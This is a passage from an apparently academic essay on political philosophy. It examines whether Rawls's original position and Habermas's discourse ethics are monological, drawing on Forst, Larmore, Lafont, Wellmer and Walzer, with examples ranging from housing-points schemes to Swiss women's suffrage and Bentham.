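A housing association that ranks applicants by points works in a similar way. It gives 10 points for each year on the waiting list and 30 for overcrowding. A man who has waited five years gets 50 points, and a woman who has waited one year in an overcrowded flat gets 40, so he comes first. At a tenants' meeting, she explains that the flat is overcrowded because she shares it with a former husband who hits her, and that the form had no place for this. The association then adds 40 points for violence at home, which brings her to 80 and puts her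 first. The clerk added the points correctly both times, and the tenants did not need to vote on his arithmetic.

Rawls concedes that one person can carry out the reasoning within the original position. He denies that this makes the device unsound, because citizens use a different kind of reasoning when they judge the device itself. Of the five questions that people conflate under the word "monological", he answers the one about authority most clearly, saying that no philosopher can declare the principles justified on everyone's behalf. He also answers the question about numbers, since anyone may join the discussion.

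Rawls's answer to the question about perspectives is weaker. The association learned about the violence only because the woman came to the meeting and spoke. Citizens at the third standpoint may bring in what they know about their own lives, but he has no rule requiring anyone to seek them out. He takes a middle position on whether actual agreement makes principles valid. Real citizens have to judge the principles reasonable, and an ideal justification would include all of them, but he does not claim that their agreement makes slavery unjust.

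Tugendhat comes close to this structure, but he gives the others a vote on the norm the reasoning produces, whereas Rawls also invites them to criticize the reasoning's starting assumptions.

### Whether discussion can change the device

The tenants changed the points scheme because the association listened to them, but it could have thanked them for their comments and done nothing. If citizens can likewise only comment on the original position, the outer level does not give them much.

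Rawls seems to confirm the suspicion in §24 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he admits that he wants to describe the original position so that it yields the desired solution. If the philosopher chooses that solution, the original position merely makes his preferences look impartial. Rawls avoids this problem only if the desired solution is the one that fits citizens' considered convictions, and if citizens can correct him when he misjudges those convictions.

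Rawls did accept corrections. He wrote a new argument for liberty in response to Hart, and he also changed the parties' motives. In 1977 the philosopher Jane English proposed a simpler way to make the parties save for later generations, which was to have them choose the saving rate they would want earlier generations to have followed. A party who does not know which generation he belongs to then has a reason to require saving even if he does not care about later generations. Rawls adopted this idea, which others had also suggested, in *Political Liberalism*. He no longer needed the assumption about heads of families that Okin objected to.

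So discussion had already changed the design of the original position before the 1995 exchange. But Hart and English were philosophers who published where Rawls would read them, so their influence does not show that an ordinary citizen could have done the same.

In one respect citizens have more power over the original position than tenants have over a points scheme, because nobody owns it. Okin did not need Rawls's permission to use it to criticize his treatment of the family. But her version had no official standing. A housing association can adopt a new scheme on a particular date, whereas citizens have no procedure for recording a redesign of the original position. They can give a revised principle public force only by putting it into a constitution or a law.

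The Spanish political theorists Rafael del Águila and Fernando Vallespín defended Rawls on this point as early as 1984. According to Rubio Carracedo, they held that Rawls tests moral judgments intersubjectively both when the parties decide and when he constructs the restrictions on them. They are right about the restrictions, at least in Rawls's later work, but less convincing about the parties' decision, since parties who all reason alike cannot test one another's judgments.

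Unlike a participant in a practical discourse, a critic of Rawls has to leave the original position, persuade people to redesign it, and then repeat the reasoning. This is slower, but it makes clear which assumption led to which conclusion. A more serious drawback, as in Carmita Wood's case, is that the parties hear the critic's objection only in the designer's words.

### If citizens reject the result

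In 1997 Rawls described the original position as only "one way to identify those political principles" that citizens may use in public argument, and expected others to prefer different ways. Public reason draws on a family of liberal conceptions of justice, including justice as fairness. Each guarantees certain basic rights, liberties and opportunities, gives these special priority, and ensures that all citizens have adequate means to use their freedoms.

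Suppose most citizens accept the equal liberties but reject the difference principle. They prefer the economy from the earlier example that gives one group 60 and the other 8, and they tax the richer group just enough to raise the poorer group to 10. If 10 is enough for people to make effective use of their freedoms, the resulting system of 58 and 10 belongs to the family. A follower of Rawls would still argue for the system of 30 and 15, but he would have only one vote, and he would have to accept the majority's law as legitimate and binding, provided that citizens and officials had argued and voted reasonably.

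The 1997 essay makes a real concession here, which largely answers an objection Rubio Carracedo had made in 1989. He had argued that Rawls claimed too much for his two principles, because Rawls could not rule out in advance that someone would find another way to reconcile liberty with equality. He thought this inconsistent with a method that is supposed to remain open to new proposals.

Rawls would not take a majority's rejection of the difference principle as proof that it was mistaken, since people can reject a sound principle because they have misunderstood it or been misled. His own example from American politics shows the risk in this reasoning. In the same essay, he lists proposals he considers sensible for Social security, the public pension system, such as raising the retirement age gradually and raising taxes soon. He predicts that none will succeed, because campaign money has paralyzed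 the political system. He may have been right about the money, but a philosopher who is already sure which proposals are sensible can always find some defect in the debate that rejected them, and he then begins to sound like the expert Habermas described.

Rawls responds differently to citizens who reject equal freedom. He requires people who propose terms of cooperation to think it at least reasonable for others, as free and equal citizens, to accept those terms. His example is Michael Servetus, a theologian burned in Calvin's Geneva in 1553. Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted him dead, but Calvin could not expect him, as an equal, to accept those reasons. A movement that wanted to burn heretics today could publish its views in the background culture, subject to the law. Rawls would call its doctrine politically unreasonable, and he thinks nothing more needs to be said about it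 within political liberalism.

This response limits the authority that the omnilogue gives to citizens, though few people would want Rawls to be more accommodating to Calvin. Citizens can persuade one another to thin the veil of ignorance, change the parties' motives or abandon the difference principle, but they cannot in the same way reject the idea that citizens are free and equal, because Rawls uses that idea to decide whose rejection counts.

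## What is left for citizens to justify and decide

Rawls gives citizens the last word on justice as fairness, provided that they accept one another as free and equal. Habermas doubted that this leaves them much to do, complaining in 1995 that they live under a constitution whose main principles a theorist has settled in advance. In his 1996 essay he added that citizens never convince one another of those principles, because each accepts them for private reasons and then observes that everyone else has accepted them too. He thus extended his objection from the imagined parties to real citizens, who know their own identities.

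### Three kinds of justification

Rawls wants a "freestanding" conception of justice, one that people can explain without relying on any comprehensive doctrine. He compares it to a module that fits into many doctrines. He works out the principles first, without tailoring them to existing doctrines, and hopes that citizens will then find support for them in what they already believe. If they do, they have an overlapping consensus. This differs from the consensus a party leader seeks when she trims a bill until enough groups can live with it. It is also more than a truce like the one between sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who tolerated each other only while neither side could win.

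In §2 of his reply to Habermas, Rawls distinguishes three kinds of justification. Suppose a Baptist, a Muslim and a woman with no religion are considering a rule that forbids the state from punishing anyone for leaving a religion.

Pro tanto justification (justification as far as it goes) uses political values alone. All three citizens can see that a party in the original position, who might represent a convert, would not risk letting the state punish conversion. The result is provisional because a citizen may still decide that other values outweigh the political ones. Rawls also wants the political conception to be complete, so that citizens can use its values to answer nearly all questions about constitutional essentials and basic justice without appealing to religion or philosophy.

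For full justification, each citizen fits the rule into their own comprehensive doctrine. The Baptist believes that God wants faith to be freely given and that forced worship is worthless. The Muslim relies on the Qur'anic verse that there is no compulsion in religion. The secular woman thinks people live better when they can examine and change their convictions. Each of them could complete this step even if nobody else accepted the rule.

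Public justification happens when all reasonable citizens have done this and take into account that the others have too. They do not examine one another's doctrines, whose contents, Rawls writes, "have no normative role in public justification". The Baptist need not decide whether the Muslim has understood the verse correctly. He cares that the Muslim supports the rule on moral grounds and so will probably keep to it even if Muslims become the majority. Rawls calls this stability for the right reasons.

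| Kind of justification | Who carries it out | What counts | Could one person complete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro tanto | Any citizen | Political values | Yes |
| Full | Each citizen separately | Political values and the citizen's own comprehensive doctrine | Yes |
| Public | All reasonable citizens | The fact that all of them have a full justification | No, but they need not exchange reasons |

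Public justification is neither monological nor dialogical. It depends on what other people believe, as a general reflective equilibrium does, but people can complete it without discussing their reasons with one another.

### Agreement without argument

In *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, Habermas asks whether an overlapping consensus helps confirm that Rawls's principles are correct or only shows that a society built on them would last. A vaccination campaign, for example, needs people to accept the vaccine, but their acceptance doesn't show that it works. Habermas thinks Rawls conflates correctness with stability when he describes his aim as practical and declines to call his conception true. Citizens have to find the principles convincing before they can form a consensus, so the theory must give them reasons that don't depend on whether a consensus forms.

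Some of Rawls's defenders accept the distinction and say he respects it. Yalcin (2015), in *A defence of public reason*, argues that the overlapping consensus shows only that citizens can give the demands of justice priority while remaining faithful to their own reasonable doctrines, and that it does not justify the content of political justice. This reading fits the first kind of justification well, since the political values already support the principles there. But it makes it harder to see why Rawls calls the third kind a justification, when a word like "assurance" would have done.

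Habermas takes up the three kinds in "'Reasonable' versus 'True'". He argues that Rawls's citizens have only two perspectives. As participants, they judge what is right from inside their own doctrines. As observers, they notice that others have reached the same conclusion. They lack a third perspective, from which they could ask together whether a rule is equally good for everyone. An overlapping consensus therefore has the structure of a compromise, which each side may accept for its own reasons, although here the reasons are moral. Habermas thinks a valid norm deserves everyone's acceptance for the same reasons. He adopts Forst's description of Rawls's procedure as a "private use of reason with public-political intent".

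Rawls has a good reply to part of this. His three citizens do share reasons, because they all began from the same political values, and they can argue about those values in public. In the omnilogue, they can argue about God as well. Habermas expects this reply and answers that each citizen uses the original position with assumptions about politics that come from a particular doctrine. He compares the result to the Golden Rule, because each citizen still judges from his own point of view. Other citizens come in only at the last stage, when a citizen can learn from their refusal that he has not looked far enough beyond his own view.

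Suppose a Baptist school that receives public money expels a fifteen-year-old boy who has stopped believing. The secular woman sees this as punishment for leaving a religion and proposes banning it in publicly funded schools. The Baptist and the Muslim reject her proposal. If she learns nothing more, she may conclude that they want to punish unbelievers. In a discussion, the Baptist explains that he is afraid of officials deciding what his church believes. The Muslim says he wants prayer to remain part of the school day for children whose parents chose the school for that reason. They might then agree on a solution none of them had thought of beforehand, in which the school must let the boy finish his education and excuse him from prayers, but may otherwise teach and worship as before. All three can accept this for the same reason, which is that it protects the boy without making the state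 a judge of doctrine.

Rawls's theory allows this conversation, and he would probably welcome it. But Habermas is right that Rawls's definition of public justification does not require it, and the example shows what citizens could lose by merely observing one another's refusals.

Habermas adds that some disagreements are too deep for this arrangement. Citizens may disagree about where politics ends, as the three did over the school, or about how to rank political values. Once they have a constitution, courts can usually settle such disputes. A dispute is harder to settle when someone denies that political values come first. Habermas's example is a Catholic who wants the law to prohibit abortion because the inviolability of life matters more to him than any political value. Rawls treats abortion as a question of balancing political values, but this assumes that the Catholic has already agreed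 to give those values priority. Courts cannot settle the matter while the consensus is still forming, because their authority depends on the constitution that citizens are trying to agree on.

Rawls may reply that a doctrine which refuses this priority in basic matters is unreasonable, but he then needs a standard of reasonableness that does not come from any one doctrine. Without such a standard, the agreement among doctrines also gives the principles little support. Agreement reached from different premises is good evidence, but it is much weaker evidence if other doctrines were excluded because they disagreed. Rawls counts only reasonable doctrines, whose followers already accept fair terms of cooperation among free and equal citizens, so their agreement about equal liberty is not very surprising.

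### Reasons that everyone can share

Forst thinks Rawls has the independent standard that Habermas asks for, but describes it badly. His 2017 article on Rawls contrasts two ways of understanding a freestanding conception. On the accommodating view, the conception stays out of disputes among doctrines so that it can fit into each of them. On the other view, which Forst calls the priority perspective, practical reason supports the conception independently, and the conception then determines which doctrines are reasonable. Forst considers the priority perspective essential. A consensus that women should not vote would be unreasonable even if almost everyone in a country shared it, women included. Ideas of justice are reasonable because people who reason properly could share them, whether or not many people do.

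Forst (2012), in *The Right to Justification*, bases his theory on a right that he thinks every person has. On his view, nobody may subject others to laws or institutions without being able to justify these to them reciprocally and generally. Reciprocity rules out claiming a right that one denies to others, or simply assuming that they share one's values. Generality rules out ignoring the objections of anyone affected. The Baptist therefore cannot justify the rule about leaving a religion by telling the Muslim what Baptists believe God wants. But he can say that each of them would object if the other's clergy had the power to punish him. They can share this reason from the start, and each can keep his religious reasons as well.

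Forst finds an early version of this argument in Pierre Bayle, a seventeenth-century French Protestant philosopher. Bayle argued that if the true church may persecute, every church will claim the right to do so, since each believes it is the true one. Habermas had made a related point in 1995 by asking whether Europe's religious wars could have ended if toleration had no moral basis independent of religion.

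Forst's proposal answers much of Habermas's complaint, because citizens can reason from a common standpoint without waiting for their doctrines to converge. But some believers would have to accept more than they would under Rawls's module. Someone who thinks God's command is the only source of moral authority may support equal liberty, but he will not agree that human reason decides which religions are reasonable. Forst also has to explain why one person could not apply his test alone, since the Baptist can imagine changing places with the Muslim without asking him. His best answer is that the Muslim has a right to justification, which entitles him to demand reasons and dispute them. The Baptist can anticipate what the Muslim will say, but cannot exercise this right for him.

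### Respect before agreement

In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Charles Larmore (1999), himself a political liberal, traces the demand for shared reasons to respect for persons, a principle that both Rawls and Habermas take for granted. He starts from the fact that states enforce their rules. Since states could not exist if force were wrong in itself, he objects only to relying on force alone. People can think and act on reasons, and an official who gets his way only by threatening them uses this ability just to make them afraid. To respect them as persons, the official must be able to justify the rule to them as well as to himself. Larmore therefore thinks the basic principles of a state need the reasonable agreement of the people who live under it.

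Larmore concludes that the duty of respect cannot itself depend on agreement. Suppose the members of a club disagree about whether they must consult everyone before changing the rules. If they consult everyone to settle this, they have already taken a side. In the same way, citizens look for principles that all can accept because they already think they owe one another respect. Larmore finds Rawls unclear on this point. Rawls says that the parties in the original position would choose his principle of legitimacy, under which political power is exercised properly only if all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse the essentials of the constitution. But Rawls also builds a commitment to justifying political terms to everyone into the design of the original position, so the parties' choice cannot be the source of that commitment.

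Habermas is more vulnerable to this argument because he says only (D) comes before the citizens' practice of self-determination. Larmore asks why anyone should accept (D). Habermas sometimes answers that religious and metaphysical views have lost their authority. Even if they have, people might conclude that the problem of political life has no solution, or that the state should just maximize welfare. They will accept (D) as a rule for politics only if they already believe they should not coerce others without being able to justify it to them.

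In the postscript to the English edition of *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas replies that citizens first grant one another rights as equals when they form a political community, and need rights against the state only after they have set it up. Larmore answers that people who recognize one another as equals at the first step have already accepted the principle of respect. Habermas can also say, as he does elsewhere, that anyone who argues sincerely treats the others as equals. Larmore doubts that so much follows from the idea of discussion alone. Many people argue sincerely about morality while believing that some norms bind even those who would never accept them.

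Larmore's argument seems right about the foundations of both theories. At least one norm gets its authority from something other than the citizens' agreement, so a person could recognize it before any discussion began. But the three citizens could not have decided what to do about the school from respect alone, and Larmore does not show that any of them could have worked out the answer without the others. He mainly argues against Habermas's belief that democracy needs no prior moral limits. If every person has a right to live only under basic principles that can be justified to him, the people as a whole may not abolish that right by vote.

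### Whether citizens can repeat the founding

Habermas's other charge concerns what he and Rawls call the liberties of the moderns, which include freedom of conscience, personal liberty and property, and the liberties of the ancients, which are the rights to take part in collective decisions. The two philosophers want to do justice to both equally. In *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, Habermas argues that Rawls fails to do so because his theory has two stages. In the first, the parties choose principles for themselves, which represents the idea of a people giving itself laws. In the second, real citizens live under institutions that already embody those principles. In his view, these citizens cannot "reignite the radical democratic embers" of the original position, because the most important arguments about legitimacy have already taken place. Their public debate helps to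 keep society stable, but they no longer experience the constitution as their own unfinished project. Habermas grants that Rawls did not intend this.

He also objects that Rawls's basic rights fix the boundary between public and private life before citizens have discussed it. *Lochner v. New York* (1905) shows why this matters. The US Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week, ruling that it interfered with the freedom of employers and workers to make contracts. Judges used this freedom to block laws passed by elected legislatures until the Court changed course in 1937. Rawls would have sided with the legislature, since he denies in *A Theory of Justice* that freedom of contract in this sense is a basic liberty. But someone has to decide which liberties are basic, and *Lochner* shows that learned people can get this wrong.

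Habermas proposes to derive both groups of liberties from the idea of citizens who regulate their lives together by law. Law leaves people free to act as they choose within its limits, so they need individual rights to be legal persons at all. Law also coerces them, so it is legitimate only if they can regard themselves as its joint authors, which requires political rights. So neither group of rights comes first. Larmore suspects that self-government still has priority in this argument, because Habermas justifies individual rights by their connection with it.

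Rawls answers the charge in §3 of his reply by explaining the purpose of his four-stage sequence, in which the veil of ignorance gradually lifts. Habermas reads the stages as a history in which theorists and founders go first and citizens come last. For Rawls, they are a framework that a citizen can use at any time to decide what she needs to know and which principles apply to a question. Military service can serve as an example:

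1. **Principles.** The parties choose equal liberty of conscience.
2. **Constitution.** Delegates decide how to protect this liberty, for instance through a bill of rights that courts enforce.
3. **Laws.** Legislators pass a conscription law that exempts people whose conscience forbids them to fight.
4. **Application.** A tribunal decides whether a particular man qualifies.

A citizen who reads that a tribunal has refused to exempt an atheist pacifist can work backwards through the stages. The tribunal may have misread the law. If the law exempts only people who believe in God, the legislators made the mistake. If the constitution allows them to favour believers in this way, she has a reason to campaign for an amendment. She can reason as a judge, legislator or framer of the constitution during an ordinary political argument, without waiting for a new founding. The sequence also leaves more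 to lawmakers than Habermas suggests, because Rawls applies the difference principle mainly at the third, legislative stage and does not count it among the constitutional essentials.

Rawls therefore describes citizens as politically autonomous if they live under a reasonably just constitution, understand and endorse it, and revise it as circumstances change. He adds that actual societies are always more or less unjust, often gravely, and that no theory could foresee all the reforms they need. American women had no vote on the constitution of 1787, and in most states they could not vote at all for more than a century. In 1920 the Nineteenth Amendment barred states from denying the vote on account of sex, which changed the terms of citizenship without a new founding. Habermas came to much the same view of constitutional history, describing it in a 2001 essay on constitutional democracy as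 a learning process in which later generations correct the founders' work and include people the founders had left out.

Perhaps Habermas wanted more than this in 1995. According to Larmore, Rawls suspected that the objection owed something to Thomas Jefferson's idea that every generation should give itself a new constitution. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that more than half the adults alive at any time would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that constitutions and laws should expire after that period. James Madison replied that a government which regularly lapsed would lose people's respect and leave dangerous gaps between constitutions. Larmore calls Jefferson's idea quixotic and does not think Habermas's complaint depends on it. He thinks Habermas wants citizens to be able to see all their political principles, including individual rights, as the product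 of their own will.

New York State has a milder version of Jefferson's idea. Every twenty years, its voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. In 2017, about 83 per cent of those who answered the question voted no. New Yorkers do not seem to have lost their political autonomy by declining to start again, since they had the power to do so and chose to keep the constitution they had. This supports Rawls's view that autonomy requires citizens to be able to revise their constitution, but not to found it anew repeatedly.

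Rawls does place some revisions beyond the reach of a vote. *Political Liberalism* argues that an amendment replacing the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and religion, with its opposite would be invalid. Rawls would call it a breakdown of the constitution, even if its supporters had followed the correct procedure. But Habermas could hardly let citizens abolish free speech either, since they would destroy the conditions under which they can act as joint authors of the law. He would base his refusal on what democratic lawmaking presupposes, and Rawls on principles that the parties would choose. The founding charge is therefore weaker than it first appears. It is most convincing against the suggestion that a theorist could complete the list of basic liberties for good.

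### Whether Habermas's procedure is itself substantive

Habermas also hopes to avoid paternalism by leaving the choice of principles to citizens. In "'Reasonable' versus 'True'," he sees a danger of paternalism whenever a philosopher offers citizens a complete design for a just society. Rawls denies in §5 of his reply that anyone can separate procedure from substance in this way.

According to Gledhill, Rawls takes the distinction between a just procedure and a just outcome from Stuart Hampshire, and the argument against separating them from Joshua Cohen. Apart from special cases such as gambling, people judge a procedure partly by the results it is likely to produce. A criminal trial without a defence lawyer would be a bad procedure because it would convict too many innocent people. Rawls applies this to Habermas, who wants discussion to be open, equal and free from coercion. Rawls argues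 that these are already substantive values, and that Habermas needs them because he would otherwise have no reason to expect reasonable results.

Rawls also warns against settling for legitimacy. A king can be the lawful heir and still govern unjustly, and a parliament can pass an unjust law by a proper vote. Suppose a city has three districts of equal size. Every adult may speak and vote, and on five occasions two of the districts combine to put a new landfill or incinerator in the third. The voting rules give no grounds for objecting to this, so a critic has to argue that the burdens are unfair, which is a judgment about the outcome. Rawls adds that a law can be somewhat unjust and still legitimate, but not if the injustice becomes too great.

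Gledhill thinks this reply answers a view that Habermas does not hold. In Anglo-American legal and democratic theory, calling a view "procedural" usually means that it requires only fair rules for deciding, whatever people decide. Habermas uses the word for a way of arguing that gives people grounds to presume its results are rationally acceptable. He complained in a note to the 1996 essay that Rawls's observations "do not capture the sense in which I use the expression 'procedure'". Majority voting in the three districts would not satisfy him, because residents of the third district have heard no argument they could accept for taking every incinerator.

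Rawls is still right that the procedure has moral content. Forst concedes the same about his own discourse theory, which he bases on a substantive moral right and does not present as neutral. Gledhill says the remaining dispute is whether citizens need separate principles to regulate their discussions or whether the principles are already implicit in how they argue. He finds Rawls's appeal to our moral sentiments more powerful but Habermas's account of the philosopher's role more convincing, and says he follows his head rather than his heart in siding with Habermas.

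This choice matters in the third district. Suppose its residents explain their objection, and the others listen carefully but still sincerely think the arrangement is fair. A follower of Rawls can tell the residents that the arrangement is unjust and name the principle it violates. Habermas can tell them to continue the discussion, but that will not prevent the next incinerator from being built. To say now that the others are wrong, he would have to appeal to a discussion that has not taken place.

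## Whether discourse ethics also relies on imagined agreement

If Habermas condemns the incinerators by appealing to a discussion that has not taken place, somebody has to work out how it would have gone, and one person can do that alone. Discourse ethics may therefore be open to the objection he made to Rawls.

In February 1959, after decades of public argument, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. Women had campaigned for the change but had no vote in the decision. Other discussions fail because time runs out, or because a tenant keeps quiet while the landlord is in the room. Habermas would say that the Swiss broke the rules of discourse and that a discussion within the rules would have ended differently, but nobody held that discussion. This leaves him with a dilemma:

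1. If the validity of a norm depends on what people actually agree to, an unjust discussion can make an unjust norm valid.
2. If it depends on what they would agree to in an ideal discussion, people can find out which norms are valid only by imagining that discussion, because no real one is ideal.
3. One person can in principle imagine a discussion alone.
4. So discourse ethics either approves unjust results or is monological.

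Habermas could object to the third step because people are bad at guessing what others would say. But his objection to Rawls was that one person could in principle complete the reasoning, however badly people do it in practice.

### The words "or could meet"

The dilemma is already present in (D). In 1983 Habermas required that valid norms "meet (or could meet)" with the approval of everyone affected. This covers both approval that people actually give and approval that they only could give. Without the words in brackets, hardly any norm would be valid, because almost none has ever had the approval of everyone it affects. The 1992 wording mentions only possible approval.

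Habermas nevertheless also insists on actual agreement. Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, quotes him criticizing the isolated thinker who claims "the authority to examine norms on behalf of all others". Such a person never finds out whether people would together form the common will he supposes. On Gaon's reading, Habermas therefore thinks there is no common will until people actually agree.

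Actual agreement is not enough either, since people may agree because they fear reprisals. Habermas adds that the discussion must be "sufficiently close to the conditions of an ideal speech situation", his earlier term for a discussion that fully follows the rules. Someone then has to judge whether an actual discussion meets that condition.

Habermas and his readers have found three ways out of the dilemma, and an essay by the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham can be used to test them. In about 1785 Bentham argued that the law should not punish sex between men, which was then punishable by hanging in England. He did not dare publish the essay, and it first appeared in full in 1978. By then Parliament had legalized such acts in private between men over twenty-one in England and Wales. If Bentham was right, the three ways out imply different accounts of what he had achieved by reasoning on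 his own.

### If agreement makes a norm right

On the constitutive reading, a norm is right because people agree to it in discourse. Habermas defends a version of this in "Rightness versus Truth", an essay in his book *Truth and Justification*. By then he had given up the view that truth consists in ideal agreement. A well may be poisoned even if a perfectly conducted discussion concludes that its water is safe. But he still held that moral rightness consists in ideal agreement, because he thinks there are no moral facts, comparable to the poison, that a perfect discussion could miss. Braga (2011) explains in *Habermas e a questão do realismo moral* that Habermas calls rightness a purely "epistemic" concept, meaning that a norm's validity consists in its acceptability. The word is confusing here because "the epistemic reading" usually refers to the view that agreement is only evidence of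 rightness.

If actual agreement made norms right, Bentham would have been wrong in 1785, and so would later reformers until enough people agreed with them. Habermas avoids this by appealing to agreement under ideal conditions. On this view, Bentham was right all along because people arguing freely and with full information would have accepted his norm. But Bentham worked this out alone, and he could not be sure that he had imagined the discussion correctly, just as Rawls's readers cannot be sure that they have imagined the original position correctly.

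The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer, once Habermas's assistant in Frankfurt, raised a different objection. He restated (U) to say that a norm is equally in everyone's interests precisely when all those affected can accept it, without coercion, as equally in everyone's interests. This is circular, because the explanation repeats the phrase it is meant to explain. Suppose an allotment society is considering a ban on bonfires, and a gardener with asthma wants to know whether it would be equally good for all. If this means only that everyone would accept it as equally good, she has to ask the others what they accept and they have to ask her, so none of them has anything to judge. In practice they would talk about smoke, plant disease and the cost of taking branches to the tip, and these reasons would explain both why the ban is fair and why they agree to it.

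Wellmer also thought that people could tell whether a discussion had weighed all interests impartially only after it had produced a norm that served them all. They would then be judging the procedure by its result, although the procedure was supposed to justify the result. He proposed dropping the requirement of consensus. Gaon rejects this as a repair of Habermas's theory, because Habermas holds that people can justify a claim to rightness only by convincing one another.

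Habermas partly answers the charge of circularity in "Rightness versus Truth". He argues that participants in a moral discussion share the aim of a social world whose rules everyone could accept, and that this aim guides them as the objective world guides people who argue about facts. The gardeners then have something to argue about besides their own agreement. But Habermas still has to explain why their acceptance makes the ban right, when the smoke and the cost of the tip already seem to make it right.

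### If agreement is evidence

The philosopher Cristina Lafont turned to the exchange with Rawls for an alternative. Her 2003 article "Procedural Justice?" uses Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedure. In fair betting, the procedure alone makes the result just. Dividing a cake has a separate standard, equal slices, and having the person who cuts choose last reliably achieves it. A criminal trial also has a separate standard, convicting only the guilty, but even a well-run trial can fail to meet it.

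Lafont argues that discourse ethics has to be like the trial if moral judgments can be correct or mistaken, as Habermas believes. A norm is correct if it is equally in everyone's interests. Discussion is a good way to find out whether it is, but people may get the answer wrong even after careful discussion. On this epistemic reading, Bentham could have known that he was right, as a detective can know who committed a burglary before the case goes to court. He would have had more reason for confidence if he had talked to the men who risked hanging and to the people who wanted to hang them.

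Treating discussion only as evidence of rightness avoids the dilemma, because unjust discussions no longer make unjust norms valid and nobody has to treat an imagined agreement as the source of rightness. It also greatly weakens Habermas's objection to Rawls. The trouble with solitary reasoning would then be that it is unreliable, which a lone reasoner could overcome with enough care. Rawls had already made the point about unreliability, with regard to legislators, in §54 of *A Theory of Justice*.

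Lafont also has to say what sort of fact the discussion discovers. In *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, López de Lizaga (2008) writes that she extends some important objections to Habermas's consensus theory of truth to morality. He criticizes the moral realism that results, which holds that a norm can be right independently of anyone's agreement. Habermas's defenders can say that a bonfire ban differs from a poisoned well because it concerns people's interests, which may change as they talk. For example, the three groups on the river wanted something different after they heard about the burial ground.

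But Lafont does not need to assume that interests are fixed. Even after the groups have revised their needs, they can be wrong about whether Rule 3 serves those needs equally. Nobody may have considered that the dam, while leaving the burial ground dry, might silt up the third group's fishing grounds. All three groups would then have sincerely agreed to a rule that was worse for one of them. Habermas can answer that an ideal discussion would have included this information. That answer protects the constitutive reading, but it requires a discussion so well informed that no group of people could ever hold it.

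### If people must keep the discussion open

Habermas often seems to hold a more practical view, on which people have a duty to hold real discussions, bring them as close to the ideal as they can, and treat the results as open to revision. They can then use the ideal to criticize a discussion without knowing what an ideal one would have concluded. Someone who learns that a juror was bribed knows that the trial was defective, even if she has no idea what an honest jury would have decided. Similarly, a Swiss critic in 1959 could object to the exclusion of women without claiming to know how they would have voted.

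This is the best reply to the dilemma, because it denies the second step. People can improve their knowledge of which norms are valid by removing defects from real discussions, without imagining a perfect one from beginning to end. The Swiss voted again in February 1971, and about two-thirds of voters accepted women's suffrage. But the voters were still all men, so the women wronged by the earlier decision could not correct it themselves and had to wait until enough men changed their minds.

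In *Insight and Solidarity* (1994), William Rehg argues that a person's own conviction about a norm depends on whether others can share it. If a driver thinks a new parking rule is fair but his disabled neighbour is still unconvinced after hearing his reasons, he should suspect that he has misunderstood how the rule would affect her. Rehg also recognizes that nobody in a large society can follow every discussion, so people have to trust that others have argued properly elsewhere. Gaon reports Christopher Zurn's criticism that Rehg favours impartial reason over arguments rooted in a particular context without proving that there is no good alternative. The need for trust also complicates the contrast with Rawls, because someone who relies on discussions she did not attend is hardly taking part in a dialogue about their results.

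On this view, Bentham had a good argument but had not yet justified his norm to anyone, because he still owed other people the chance to answer him. This describes well what was wrong with England in 1785, where the men most affected could not speak openly without risking their lives. But if Bentham had been able to reprieve a condemned man, he should surely have done so at once, relying on what he had worked out alone. A law that can be revised may do little harm while people argue about it, but when a mistake would be irreversible, as with an execution, someone may have to judge now what a fair discussion would conclude.

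### Conversations with a designed ending

In *A Critique of Philosophical Conversation*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer doubts that philosophers who appeal to discussion leave people anything to discuss. He begins with Plato's *Republic*, in which Socrates argues at length while Glaucon says "Certainly", "Of course" and "I entirely agree". Real arguments seldom end like this. In David Hume's dialogues on religion, one character walks out, and readers remain unsure which speaker represents Hume. In real conversations, people also agree because they are tired or afraid, and disagree out of pride. A philosopher who wants a conclusion that binds everyone has to design the conversation to rule out these bad agreements and disagreements.

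Rawls secures agreement by hiding from the parties whatever might divide them. The American legal theorist Bruce Ackerman writes dialogues in which a policewoman named Commander disallows any claim that the speaker's own values are superior. In Walzer's account, Habermas's participants may assert only interests and values they can universalize. Walzer thinks that with a design of this kind, "it is hardly necessary to have a conversation". Rousseau, whose idea of the general will resembles Habermas's position, wanted citizens to deliberate without communicating with each other.

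Walzer also asks where the participants get their facts. To argue about distributive justice, they need to know how economies and governments affect each other. Some experts hold that capitalist markets support democracy, and others that market inequalities are incompatible with it. If the designer of the conversation gives the participants one of these accounts as settled fact, he has largely decided what they will say about justice. He also has to assume that people should be equal in order to set up a discussion among equals, even though that discussion is supposed to show whether they should be.

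These arguments work better against Rawls's parties, or Ackerman's characters, than against Habermas. His participants speak for themselves, and his rules let them introduce any assertion and express their desires and needs. (U) applies to the norm they end up considering, so a member of the third group can talk about the graves without first showing that everyone has an interest in them. Habermas said that discussion would be "robbed of all content" if people left out their needs and histories. In *Between Facts and Norms*, published after Walzer's article, he also made room for the unorganized public debate that Walzer values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this model, public opinion forms in "wild," unregulated discussion and then reaches parliaments, which turn it into law.

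But if people may say what they like, there is little reason to expect them to agree. Walzer points out that philosophers already come fairly close to Habermas's ideal. They regard one another as rough equals, share much of their information and look for universal principles, yet they still produce what he calls the equivalents of hung juries. Losing an argument doesn't settle the matter either, because the loser later thinks of what he should have said. Habermas apparently expects people's values to converge as they talk, but Walzer sees no reason to think they will. If Walzer is right, few norms will satisfy (U) in practice, unless a theorist predicts an agreement that the participants have not reached.

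Walzer prefers real talk, which produces decisions that hold until someone reopens them. He adds that democracies also need forms of speech that are not conversations among equals. For example, a minister facing questions in parliament has to answer them and may not question her questioners. Habermas could accept this inequality, since citizens might agree in a free discussion that ministers should submit to it. But he would then be defending parliamentary questioning by its results, as Rawls defends the procedures of a fair trial.

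### Whether participants have to leave their lives behind

Gaon thinks Habermas makes two incompatible demands of participants. To represent real differences, they must bring their own histories, loyalties and needs. To be impartial, they must be able to distance themselves from every existing form of life. If they bring everything with them, their agreement will reflect their partial views. If they leave it all behind, they all become the same abstract reasoner, and Habermas has only replaced the solitary thinker he found in Kant with several identical ones.

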